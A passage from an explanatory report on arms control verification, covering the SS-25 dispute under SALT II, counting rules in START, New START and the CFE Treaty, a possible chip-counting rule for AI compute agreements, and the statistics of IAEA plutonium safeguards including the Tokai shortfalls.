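Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. Earle personally believed the Soviets encrypted more once the United States had made clear it would not ratify the treaty. American officials said the SS-25 was encrypted most heavily, and the White House treated the encryption as a separate violation.

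Encrypting telemetry gave the Soviets some control over the verifier's measurement error. A party that hides data can widen the range of possible weights and then argue that the evidence is inconclusive, so it is reasonable to give it less benefit of the doubt. But open telemetry from the SS-25 would have settled only that missile's side of the comparison with the SS-13, because the poor data on the SS-13 came from tests in the 1960s.

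### Measurement, definition or breach

The argument that the SS-25 dispute was about measurement was strongest in early 1984. The missile had flown only four or five times, much of its telemetry was encrypted, and the Americans lacked full data on the SS-13. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that nobody could establish a violation of the new-type rule without better evidence. Measurement uncertainty fits the warhead charge well, since that charge concerned the difference between 45 and 50 percent, but it fits the new-type charge less well because the estimated excess was at least ten times the permitted difference.

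Akhromeyev's reply points to a dispute over definitions. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such treaties, thought the administration's case would stay weak until officials explained why they left some devices out of the SS-13's throw-weight but counted the instruments on the SS-25. The treaty's definition supports part of this criticism, since it includes penetration aids and does not list test instruments. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, conceded in a television interview that there were questions about whether the SS-25 fitted the treaty's language "in a purely technical sense". The Stanford researchers found that the Soviet side had a reasonable though legalistic case, and that the American side had a reasonable case based on the rule's purpose.

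Those who saw a plain breach could point to the size of the estimated excess and to the age of the SS-13, since a missile from 1983 was unlikely to match one from the mid-1960s so closely in every respect. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that American intelligence analysts were convinced the SS-25 had too many improvements to be a modernisation, but also that the imprecise definition might leave a loophole. The Soviet proposal to restrict only increases suggests that, before it signed, Moscow was looking for a way to build a second missile, though a government can plan to use a loophole and still stay within the text.

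The SS-25 probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet defence holds only if something large was left out of the SS-13's weight, and the only government that could have documented such an omission chose not to. The published evidence does not prove a violation, because the Americans never showed how they had calculated the SS-13's throw-weight. Better instruments would not have settled the dispute unless both sides had also agreed on what to weigh.

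The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments were supposed to resolve such questions in private, made no progress. According to Duffy, the Americans simply accused the Soviets and told them to end the programme, and the Soviets supplied no useful data.

### The end of SALT II and the definition in START

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments had said they would not undercut it. In June 1985 Reagan promised to keep observing it if the Soviets showed similar restraint and corrected their violations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports. Tass, the Soviet news agency, answered that no second new type existed. That October, Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25 and called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile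 Violates Pact*.

In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing continuing Soviet noncompliance. He named two programmes, the SS-25 and the encryption of telemetry. Weinberger said on 1 June that the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s and that each was a violation.

The dispute gave Reagan a reason to abandon the limits, but probably not his only one. He had called the treaty "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign (Holmes, *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, 1985), and it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if ratified. The United States was also developing a second new missile, the single-warhead Midgetman. Officials said this was not yet a violation because the missile was far from its first flight test.

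START, which the two countries signed in 1991, defined a new type differently. The table compares the treaty text of SALT II with the definition in the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*.

| Characteristic | Change that made a missile new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant | Any | Any |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
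| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in the length of the first stage |

Under START, a 50 percent increase in throw-weight would have made the SS-25 a new type only if the first stage had also changed in length. The throw-weight test therefore depended partly on a length that inspectors could check with a tape measure.

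The definition's purpose had also changed. Under SALT II, a party wanted its missile to count as old because it could have only one new type. START had no such quota, and a party could gain from having a missile count as new, because old types kept the warhead numbers the treaty had assigned them. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the thresholds were meant to require substantial engineering and flight-testing before a party could claim a new type. Because the required change was large, a small measurement error was less likely to matter.

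The negotiators also dealt with the baseline. The two countries exchanged the technical characteristics of their missiles, and the treaty banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exceptions. A party that claimed a new type on the basis of throw-weight had to compare the missile's throw-weight and first-stage length with those of the same older missile. It also had to demonstrate the throw-weight in flight, and the State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* set a reference distance of 11,000 kilometres for ICBMs. If the claim rested on launch-weight, the other side had the right to weigh both missiles or to determine their weights by another agreed method.

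## Counting rules in START, New START and the CFE Treaty

START, whose definition of a new missile type replaced the five percent rule, also capped the number of warheads on each side's long-range missiles and bombers. Warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, where satellites cannot see them, so estimating each missile's load would have given verifiers thousands of uncertain readings. The negotiators instead agreed on counting rules that assigned a number of warheads to each kind of missile. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered tanks and similar weapons, and New START, signed in 2010, also used counting rules.

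### START I: one number for each type of missile

The 1991 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* on strategic reductions, now usually called START I, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. A memorandum listed a number of warheads for each existing type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many, even if it carried fewer. A launcher counted as full even if the missile was out for repairs. (The SS-13 and the SS-25 had separate entries in the list of existing types, so it no longer mattered whether one was a version of the other.)

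A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles released in any one of its flight tests. Practice releases also counted. If a missile released six reentry vehicles and then repeated the release manoeuvre four times without releasing anything, its type counted as carrying ten.

A party could still have tested a large missile with only a few warheads and added more after deployment. For most new types, the treaty therefore set a minimum, which was

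0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the missile,

rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 300 kilograms gives 5.3, so it would count as carrying at least five warheads even if no test had used more than three.

This rule reintroduced some measurement error. If the true throw-weight was 3,700 kilograms, the formula gives 4.9, and the minimum falls to four. Most small errors disappear in rounding, but an error that moves the result across a whole number changes the count by one warhead for every missile of that type.

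The rules for bombers were cruder. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Each additional bomber of this type counted as the number of those missiles it was equipped to carry. Every other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

Under START, either side could lower the number of warheads counted for each missile of a few existing types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total, but it had to make the change hard to reverse. For the American Minuteman III, and for any other missile whose count fell by more than two, the side had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one. Land-based missiles of the same type with different warhead counts could not share a base.

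By the end of START I, the counted total was far above the real one. In the last data exchange, in July 2009, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The Pentagon put the number deployed at fewer than 2,200. Some missiles carried fewer warheads than the treaty counted, but this explains only part of the gap. The Pentagon's figure followed the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which let each country decide which of its warheads were deployed.

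### New START: real warheads on missiles, one per bomber

New START set three limits for each side, which applied from seven years after its entry into force:

- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on them
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The third limit was meant to stop a party from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

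For missiles, the parties counted the reentry vehicles actually on board instead of using an attributed number. Reentry vehicles with conventional warheads counted too, but decoys and ballast did not. A missile removed for maintenance no longer counted as deployed, and its owner had five days to notify the other side.

New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. That would have ignored the weapons stored on or near the bases, which the bombers can carry. The negotiators settled on one, reasoning that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

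Counting rules can have a large effect on a total. Suppose a hypothetical force has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers with room for 20 cruise missiles each. Suppose also that START I would have attributed three warheads to each land-based missile, eight to each submarine missile and ten to each bomber.

| Part of the force | START I count | New START count | Loaded on an ordinary day | Loaded with full bombers |
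|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 240 submarine missiles | 1,920 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| 60 bombers | 600 | 60 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Total | 3,720 | 1,420 | 1,360 | 2,560 |

This force is 130 warheads under New START's limit, but with its bombers full it could deliver 65 percent more warheads than the limit. The START I count is 1,160 higher than that total, and the New START count is 1,140 lower. On an ordinary day, when the bombers are empty, the New START count is nearly exact.

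The rule also gives planners a reason to favor bombers. Replacing one submarine missile that carries four warheads with one bomber lowers the treaty count by three but raises the number of deliverable warheads by 16. A critical commentary, New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, argued that because of the bomber rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The official reasoning is sound if the main concern is a surprise attack, but weaker if the aim is to limit how many warheads a country could deliver in a long war.

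Both sides knew about this inaccuracy when they signed, which distinguishes it from a seismologist's error. Each government could calculate how far the bomber rule understated the other's force, and neither could attribute the difference to instrument error.

### How inspectors checked one missile

START I inspectors only had to establish that a missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. An excerpt published by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that the inspection report contained a yes-or-no question on this point. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors could watch the top of the silo or launch tube throughout, to make sure nobody removed a reentry vehicle before they looked.

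Under New START, each side declared the number of warheads on every missile, and the declared number had to match the actual number exactly. Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at the other's bases for deployed missiles and bombers. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and read its unique identifier, a permanent code that the owner had applied. The hosts then showed them the front section, with covers hiding the design of the warheads, and the inspectors counted the reentry vehicles. If the hosts said an object was a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

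The treaty still required some measurement. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors had to measure each dimension of an object at least twice, and results within three percent of the declared figure were accepted. A satellite reading of a silo's position could differ from the declared position by up to 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres from north to south. The reading was accepted even if it was also within tolerance for a neighbouring silo. These tolerance bands helped inspectors confirm what they were looking at, but a party could not use them to hide an extra warhead.

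If inspectors found five reentry vehicles on a missile declared to have four, New START imposed no automatic penalty. The inspectors could record the discrepancy in their report. If they had a question about an object or building, they could ask the hosts to photograph it, and both sides signed the prints. The governments could then raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for such questions. One extra warhead would prove that the declaration was wrong, but the country's total might still be well below the limit of 1,550.

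Counting removed most of the reading error but left sampling error, because inspectors saw only a few missiles a year. Suppose a country with 640 missiles put an undeclared extra warhead on 64 of them, exceeding the limit by about 4 percent. If each of the ten annual inspections checked a random missile, the chance of finding at least one of the 64 would be about 65 percent in a year and 88 percent in two. With extra warheads on only six missiles, the chance would be about 9 percent a year. But a single find would be much stronger evidence than a seismic reading slightly above 150 kilotons, because an inspector is unlikely to mistake four objects for five.

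### The converted launchers and bombers

The most persistent dispute over New START's totals was about launchers and bombers that the United States had stopped counting. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by destroying it, or by converting it under agreed procedures so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. When the limits took effect in February 2018, its total of launchers and bombers was exactly 800.

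Russia objected that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers had lost their nuclear role. If all 97 still counted, the American total was 897. Russia also rejected an American decision to reclassify a few silos as training launchers. The two governments disagreed about whether a disabled tube was still a launcher. Neither disputed the number of tubes or aircraft, so a more accurate count could not have resolved the disagreement.

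Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*). Russia suspended its participation two years later, with the conversion dispute still unresolved. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending its three limits, its counting rules and the right to inspect.

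In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of arms control agreements, using a database of 31 agreements. START I ranked first and New START second. The score reflects features such as the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, so it does not show how closely counted totals matched the real ones. New START's high-scoring provisions also did not prevent what the researchers call its failed renewal.

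### What counted as a tank

The CFE Treaty had to cover a much greater variety of equipment. Under the official British edition, HMSO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could each keep, as a group:

- 20,000 battle tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

These limits applied between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

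The CFE Treaty's definitions relied on features that an inspector could check. A tracked armoured fighting vehicle was a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes, excluding fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, and had a fully rotating gun of at least 75 millimetres. A similar vehicle of 16 tonnes would normally be a "heavy armament combat vehicle", which fell under a different limit. The parties listed existing types by name to avoid weighing and measuring everything, and every version of a listed tank counted as a tank.

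Armoured personnel carriers caused more trouble, because armies use the same hull for command posts, radio vehicles and ammunition carriers. The negotiators created a category of "look-alikes" for vehicles that have the same chassis as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resemble it from outside, but have no gun of 20 millimetres or more and cannot transport an infantry squad. Countries had to report their look-alikes, but these did not count toward the limits.

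The CFE Treaty counted the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle, as a personnel carrier. If its owner removed the seats on the left-hand side and welded in ammunition racks at six or more points, it became an MT-LB-AT, which the treaty classed as a look-alike and did not count. An inspector would have to look inside to tell the two apart.

### Exempt holdings and unreported changes

Some equipment was exempt because of its location or its owner's plans for it: weapons still in the factory, weapons used only for research, museum pieces, and weapons awaiting export. Equipment passing through the area was exempt for up to seven days.

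The CFE Treaty exempted weapons awaiting disposal from its limits, up to one percent of a country's declared holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. No more than 200 of these could be tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, and no more than 50 could be aircraft and helicopters. These two caps presumably applied only to the 250-item allowance, since otherwise no country could exempt more than 250 items. The percentage gave the larger allowance only to countries with more than 25,000 items, and a country with 1,000 items could leave up to a quarter of them uncounted if they were awaiting disposal.

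Internal security forces could hold armoured personnel carriers, and up to 1,000 of the better-armed infantry fighting vehicles, without these counting towards the limits. The drafters evidently expected some abuse, because a country that reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two successive years had to explain why if another party asked.

Small changes in holdings also did not have to be reported immediately. A government had to notify the other parties within five days only if a unit's holdings in any category had changed by 10 percent or more since the last annual exchange of data. A regiment with 90 tanks could therefore gain eight without a special notice, and forty such regiments could gain 320. The increase would appear in the next annual exchange, and the overall limits still applied.

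### The Soviet naval infantry

The first serious dispute began on 19 November 1990, when the countries signed the CFE Treaty and exchanged data on their forces. The Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items. It corrected some of this in February 1991 but still left out almost 5,500, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. Most belonged to the units in this table.

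| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union had transferred three motorised rifle divisions from the army to the navy's coastal defence and infantry forces. Their tanks were still in Europe, but Moscow now said that the treaty did not cover them. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, argued that they might belong in a future agreement on naval forces. His argument had some basis, because the mandate for the talks had excluded naval forces. But the treaty counted all tanks in the area except those on a list of exemptions, which did not include naval infantry. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading.

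The history *Over my dead body!* takes its title from what the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told Yazov about accepting the Soviet position on naval units. It also describes a second dispute, over a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 items that American officials suspected in the Soviet data. In January 1991, new intelligence estimates reduced this to between 2,000 and 3,000, or 3 to 5 percent of what the Soviets had declared, and the discrepancy no longer affected ratification. Better information largely settled that dispute, but it did not help resolve the one over naval units, because both sides already had those figures. The United States refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviets gave way.

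The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that in May, Mikhail Gorbachev sent Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the general staff, to Washington with orders not to return without a solution. As a compromise, the Soviet government made a legally binding statement outside the treaty at a conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991, and the other countries accepted it. The statement used the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" for the disputed weapons, which let each side keep its own view of whether the treaty limited them.

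The naval and coastal units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to make equal reductions elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. With these units included, it could have no more than 13,150 tanks in the area. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the same figure. Half of the 933 tanks and half of the 1,080 artillery pieces had to be destroyed or converted inside the area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, and the Soviets agreed to 467.

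The Soviets kept some of what they had gained by the transfer. They could meet 753 of the 1,725 armoured vehicle reductions by turning MT-LBs into look-alikes. The rocket forces' 1,701 personnel carriers stayed outside the count, under a separate cap, partly because American officials wanted Soviet nuclear materials to be well guarded. The naval units also stayed off the list of sites open to routine inspection, which reduced the Soviet quota of routine inspections because each country's quota depended on the number of units on its list. Other countries could still visit the naval units through challenge inspections.

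### Temporary deployments in the adapted treaty

After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, limits for two alliances made little sense. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) replaces them with national ceilings on what each country owns and territorial ceilings on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery within its borders, including any that belong to its allies.

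A country could exceed its territorial ceiling during exercises and temporary deployments, normally by up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces. In "exceptional circumstances" the allowance tripled to 459, 723 and 420. The original treaty had used the same numbers for extra forces in its northern and southern flank regions, with the larger set applying to a whole alliance and the smaller to any one country.

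The allowance let a country openly exceed a ceiling and was unrelated to measurement error. A country that used it had to explain why and give updates every two months. Exceeding the smaller allowance triggered a conference of all the parties. An exercise that kept a country over its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment, but the article on such deployments set no maximum length. A government could therefore have called a deployment temporary for years, as long as it kept filing reports.

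The new text also replaced the flat exemption of 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles for internal security forces with a narrower one. Each country could leave uncounted the largest of three numbers: its holdings in those forces in November 1990, five percent of its national ceiling for armoured combat vehicles, or 100. Tying one option to a past date made it harder for a country to create a large security force to store vehicles in.

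Nobody tested these rules, because the adapted treaty never took effect. NATO countries were still refusing to ratify it at the 2006 review conference, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference*, and Russia had not carried out some of its 1999 commitments. Vladimir Putin abandoned the original treaty in 2015, according to *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy* (Wilcox, 2020).

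### A counting rule for chips

The hardest disputes under these treaties were about classification. The parties argued over whether a disabled tube still counted as a launcher and whether a tank that belonged to the navy still counted as a tank under the CFE Treaty. A compute limit that uses a counting rule is likely to raise similar arguments.

Parties to an AI agreement could list AI chips by type, as the CFE Treaty listed tanks, and give each type an agreed number of operations per second that assumes a fixed utilisation. The verifier would check serial numbers, count the chips of each type and multiply each count by the agreed number. This would remove the arguments about power readings and recomputed activations. Operators would not have to explain operations missing because of inefficient software, and could not use a faulty meter as an excuse for cheating.

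The result would be simple but inaccurate. If the agreed utilisation is 40 percent, an operator that reaches 60 percent does 50 percent more computing than the rule counts, without breaking it, and one that reaches only 20 percent does half as much as the rule counts. As with New START's bombers, parties would have a reason to invest in whatever the rule undercounts, in this case the gains from efficient software and faster number formats. The parties would have to revise the agreed numbers regularly, and a party that gained from the old ones could delay this. Under the CFE Treaty, a joint body decided such updates by consensus, so one objection could block a decision.

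A chip count also limits capacity, not use. It cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, or how long a run lasts. It also misses undeclared chips. A manufacturer could design a chip that performs just below the threshold for being counted, and a party could buy more of those instead.

Even a small exemption could leave a lot of computing power uncounted. If a party had a million chips and could leave one percent uncounted as awaiting disposal, the same share as in the CFE Treaty, it could exempt 10,000 chips. If these were H100s, they could exceed 10²⁵ operations in about a month. An exemption for military or intelligence agencies could be far larger, and a government could exploit it by reassigning chips to those agencies on paper, as the Soviet Union did with three divisions. A safer rule would count every chip on a party's territory,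 whoever operates it, and state any exemption as a small fixed number instead of a percentage.

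## Missing plutonium and the statistics of nuclear safeguards

Inspectors can count warheads and chips because they come in separate pieces. They can't count the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to extract it. Operators turn the plutonium into new fuel, but a government could also use it in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has to judge from measurements whether any is missing. The negotiators of the nuclear test limit left "slight" undefined, but the IAEA gave figures for how often it was willing to be wrong.

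### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator cleans out the equipment, measures the plutonium in the plant and compares the result with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE,

where PB is the stock at the beginning, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 300 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg as product and waste. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator measures 380 kg, the MUF is 20 kg.

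According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the MUF should be zero at a site where the material comes in countable items, and any other figure needs investigating. In a plant that handles material in bulk, inspectors expect some MUF, because all four terms contain measurement error and some material sticks to the equipment. A negative MUF means that the operator found more material than expected.

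To judge whether a MUF is suspiciously large, inspectors combine the errors in the four terms into a standard deviation. The IAEA expects this standard deviation to be about 1 percent of the plutonium handled at a reprocessing plant, 0.2 percent of the uranium at an enrichment plant, and 25 percent of the material in a separate waste store.

The agency measures losses against the significant quantity, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, including material wasted in manufacturing. For plutonium this is 8 kg. Unlike Iran's later caps on heavy water and enriched uranium, the limit on diversion (secretly removing material from peaceful use) is zero, so the alarm level and the tolerance band are the same number.

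In 1977, an advisory group proposed goals of a 90 to 95 percent detection probability and a 5 percent false alarm rate (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the group called these figures provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. The IAEA's 2001 glossary still put the false alarm rate at 5 percent or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1 percent as an example.

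### Why 8 kg disappears in a large plant

For a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For the test to catch a real loss 95 percent of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The smallest loss the test can catch at these rates is therefore 3.29 standard deviations. To catch a loss of 8 kg, the verifier needs a standard deviation of no more than about 2.4 kg (8 / 3.29).

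At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. The alarm level is then 132 kg, and the smallest loss that can be detected while meeting the goals is 263 kg, or almost 33 significant quantities. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation for the Rokkasho plant in Japan in 1990, with a result of 246 kg.

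The table assumes 5 percent false alarms and one balance a year.

| Plutonium handled per year | Error | Standard deviation | Smallest loss caught 95% of the time | Chance of catching an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 1% | 2.4 kg | 7.9 kg | 95% |
| 800 kg | 1% | 8 kg | 26 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg | 6% |
| 8,000 kg | 0.2% | 16 kg | 53 kg | 13% |

At the largest plant, the alarm goes off 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing and 6 percent of the time when 8 kg is missing, so inspectors can learn almost nothing from it about a loss of that size. Measuring five times as accurately helps little. The plant would need a measurement error of about 0.03 percent to meet the goals.

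Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports do. This would help at the medium-sized plant, where a false alarm rate of 20 percent would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 26 to 56 percent. At the largest plant, the chance would rise only to 23 percent, barely above the false alarm rate. The stricter false alarm rate of 1 percent in the 2022 glossary makes losses harder to detect, so a 95 percent chance of detection requires a standard deviation of at most 2.0 kg instead of 2.4 kg.

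For some years the IAEA openly used a weaker standard for large plants, called the accountancy verification goal. It was either 8 kg or about 3.3 percent of the plutonium handled in a year, whichever was larger. The tolerance band was therefore based on how accurately the instruments could measure, regardless of how many bombs the missing material could make. The agency later dropped the standard, and its revised inspection criteria of 1991 do not mention it. Lyman says that some people saw this as an attempt to tighten the rules, but that it could also have been a way to hide how poorly the measurements performed.

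Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, also disputes the 8 kg figure. He and his colleagues argued that a skilled designer needs far less plutonium and that the agency should cut the figure to about an eighth. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, even the smallest plant in the table would fail the test.

### Checking the operator's books

A state that removes plutonium can keep accurate books and hope that inspectors attribute the gap to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The state can also falsify the books so that they balance, in which case inspectors have to take their own measurements of containers and compare them with the declared contents.

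They rarely measure every container. The IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number that somebody must have tampered with to obtain the target amount, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kg could empty four, and for a 90 percent chance of checking at least one of the four, inspectors need to check 88. If the thief instead takes 5 percent from each of 80 containers, checking six is enough, but the instruments have to be good enough to notice that 5 percent is missing.

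*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that inspectors use both quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large removals from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small removals from many.

### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977, but denied that anyone had removed the material (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time, and an official blamed the gap mostly on poor measurements and miscalculations, according to a story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The shortfall was almost 3 percent of the expected total and more than 25 significant quantities.

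Lyman notes that this was, strictly speaking, a difference between shipper and receiver, not MUF. The reactor's operator only calculates how much plutonium the used fuel should contain, and the reprocessing plant takes the first measurement once the fuel has dissolved.

In April the government published a breakdown of the 206 kg, which The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported:

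| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The government now put the discrepancy at 59 kg and said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste and old fuel tubes is hard to measure.

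Random error could not have produced the original gap of 206 kg. The plant handled on average about 280 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 percent would be 2.8 kg a year. If these errors were independent, their total over 25 years would have a standard deviation of only about 14 kg. If the plant instead had the same 1 percent bias every year, the total error would be about 71 kg, which is still far below 206 kg but would cover the remaining 59 kg. Calculations of the plutonium in used fuel may be less accurate than this, which would make an innocent explanation easier.

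The IAEA had inspected Tokai since the plant opened, but it did not reach an agreement with Japan to take random samples from the waste tanks until 1996. In 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that further studies and better methods followed while the plant was shut down. The explanation came seven years after the sampling agreement and 26 years after the plant opened. Throughout the public dispute, the agency said it was confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

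The evidence from the waste tanks makes that conclusion plausible. But the IAEA's glossary warns that a state can use unverified entries for discarded material, waste and radioactive decay to adjust the MUF and hide a diversion. Entries of these kinds explained 147 of Tokai's 206 kg, so the case depended on whether inspectors could check them independently. They could check the largest item because the waste was still in storage, either in tanks or solidified into glass. Computing leaves no such residue, so a verifier who questions an old training run has only the logs, data and saved copies of the model that the operator kept.

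A separate case at Tokai involved a plant that made plutonium fuel. Lyman recounts that powder had collected in its equipment since it opened in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator measured the powder in place with an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg was missing. The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the sealed glove boxes in which staff handled the plutonium, and the operator refused. After an American campaign group publicised the case, officials at Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which oversaw the country's nuclear programmes, confirmed that the powder was in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

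The innocent explanation seems to have been largely correct in both cases, but for years the agency faced a gap that could have concealed a diversion.

### Sudden and gradual losses

The IAEA distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once or within a short time, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period. Inspectors need to detect abrupt diversion quickly, and they need accurate measurements to detect protracted diversion.

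The IAEA has aimed to detect an abrupt diversion of separated plutonium within a month. Cochran finds this puzzling, because the agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks.

A test applied to one period at a time detects an abrupt loss well but a gradual one poorly. Suppose a small plant closes its material balance every month with a measurement error that has a standard deviation of 1 kg and is independent from month to month. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent a year, the monthly alarm level has to be 2.63 kg. If a thief takes 8 kg in one month, the alarm is almost certain to go off. If the thief spreads the same 8 kg over a year, taking two thirds of a kilogram each month, the chance of an alarm is 2.5 percent a month, or 26 percent over the year.

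The natural remedy is to add up the monthly figures. The 12-month total has a standard deviation of 3.5 kg (the square root of 12, times 1 kg), so the alarm level for the total is 5.7 kg.

| Pattern of an 8 kg loss | Chance of an alarm from monthly tests | Chance of an alarm from the 12-month total |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | Over 99% | 75% |
| Spread evenly over 12 months | 26% | 75% |

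The cumulative test detects the gradual loss much more often, but it may detect an abrupt one almost a year late. Adding up balances also cancels some measurement errors. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if the operator measures it 1 kg too low, the first month shows a false loss and the second an equal false gain, which cancel in the total.

Page's test, a form of the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, gives an answer every month without waiting for the end of the year. After each balance, the verifier updates a running score:

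new score = old score + MUF − k.

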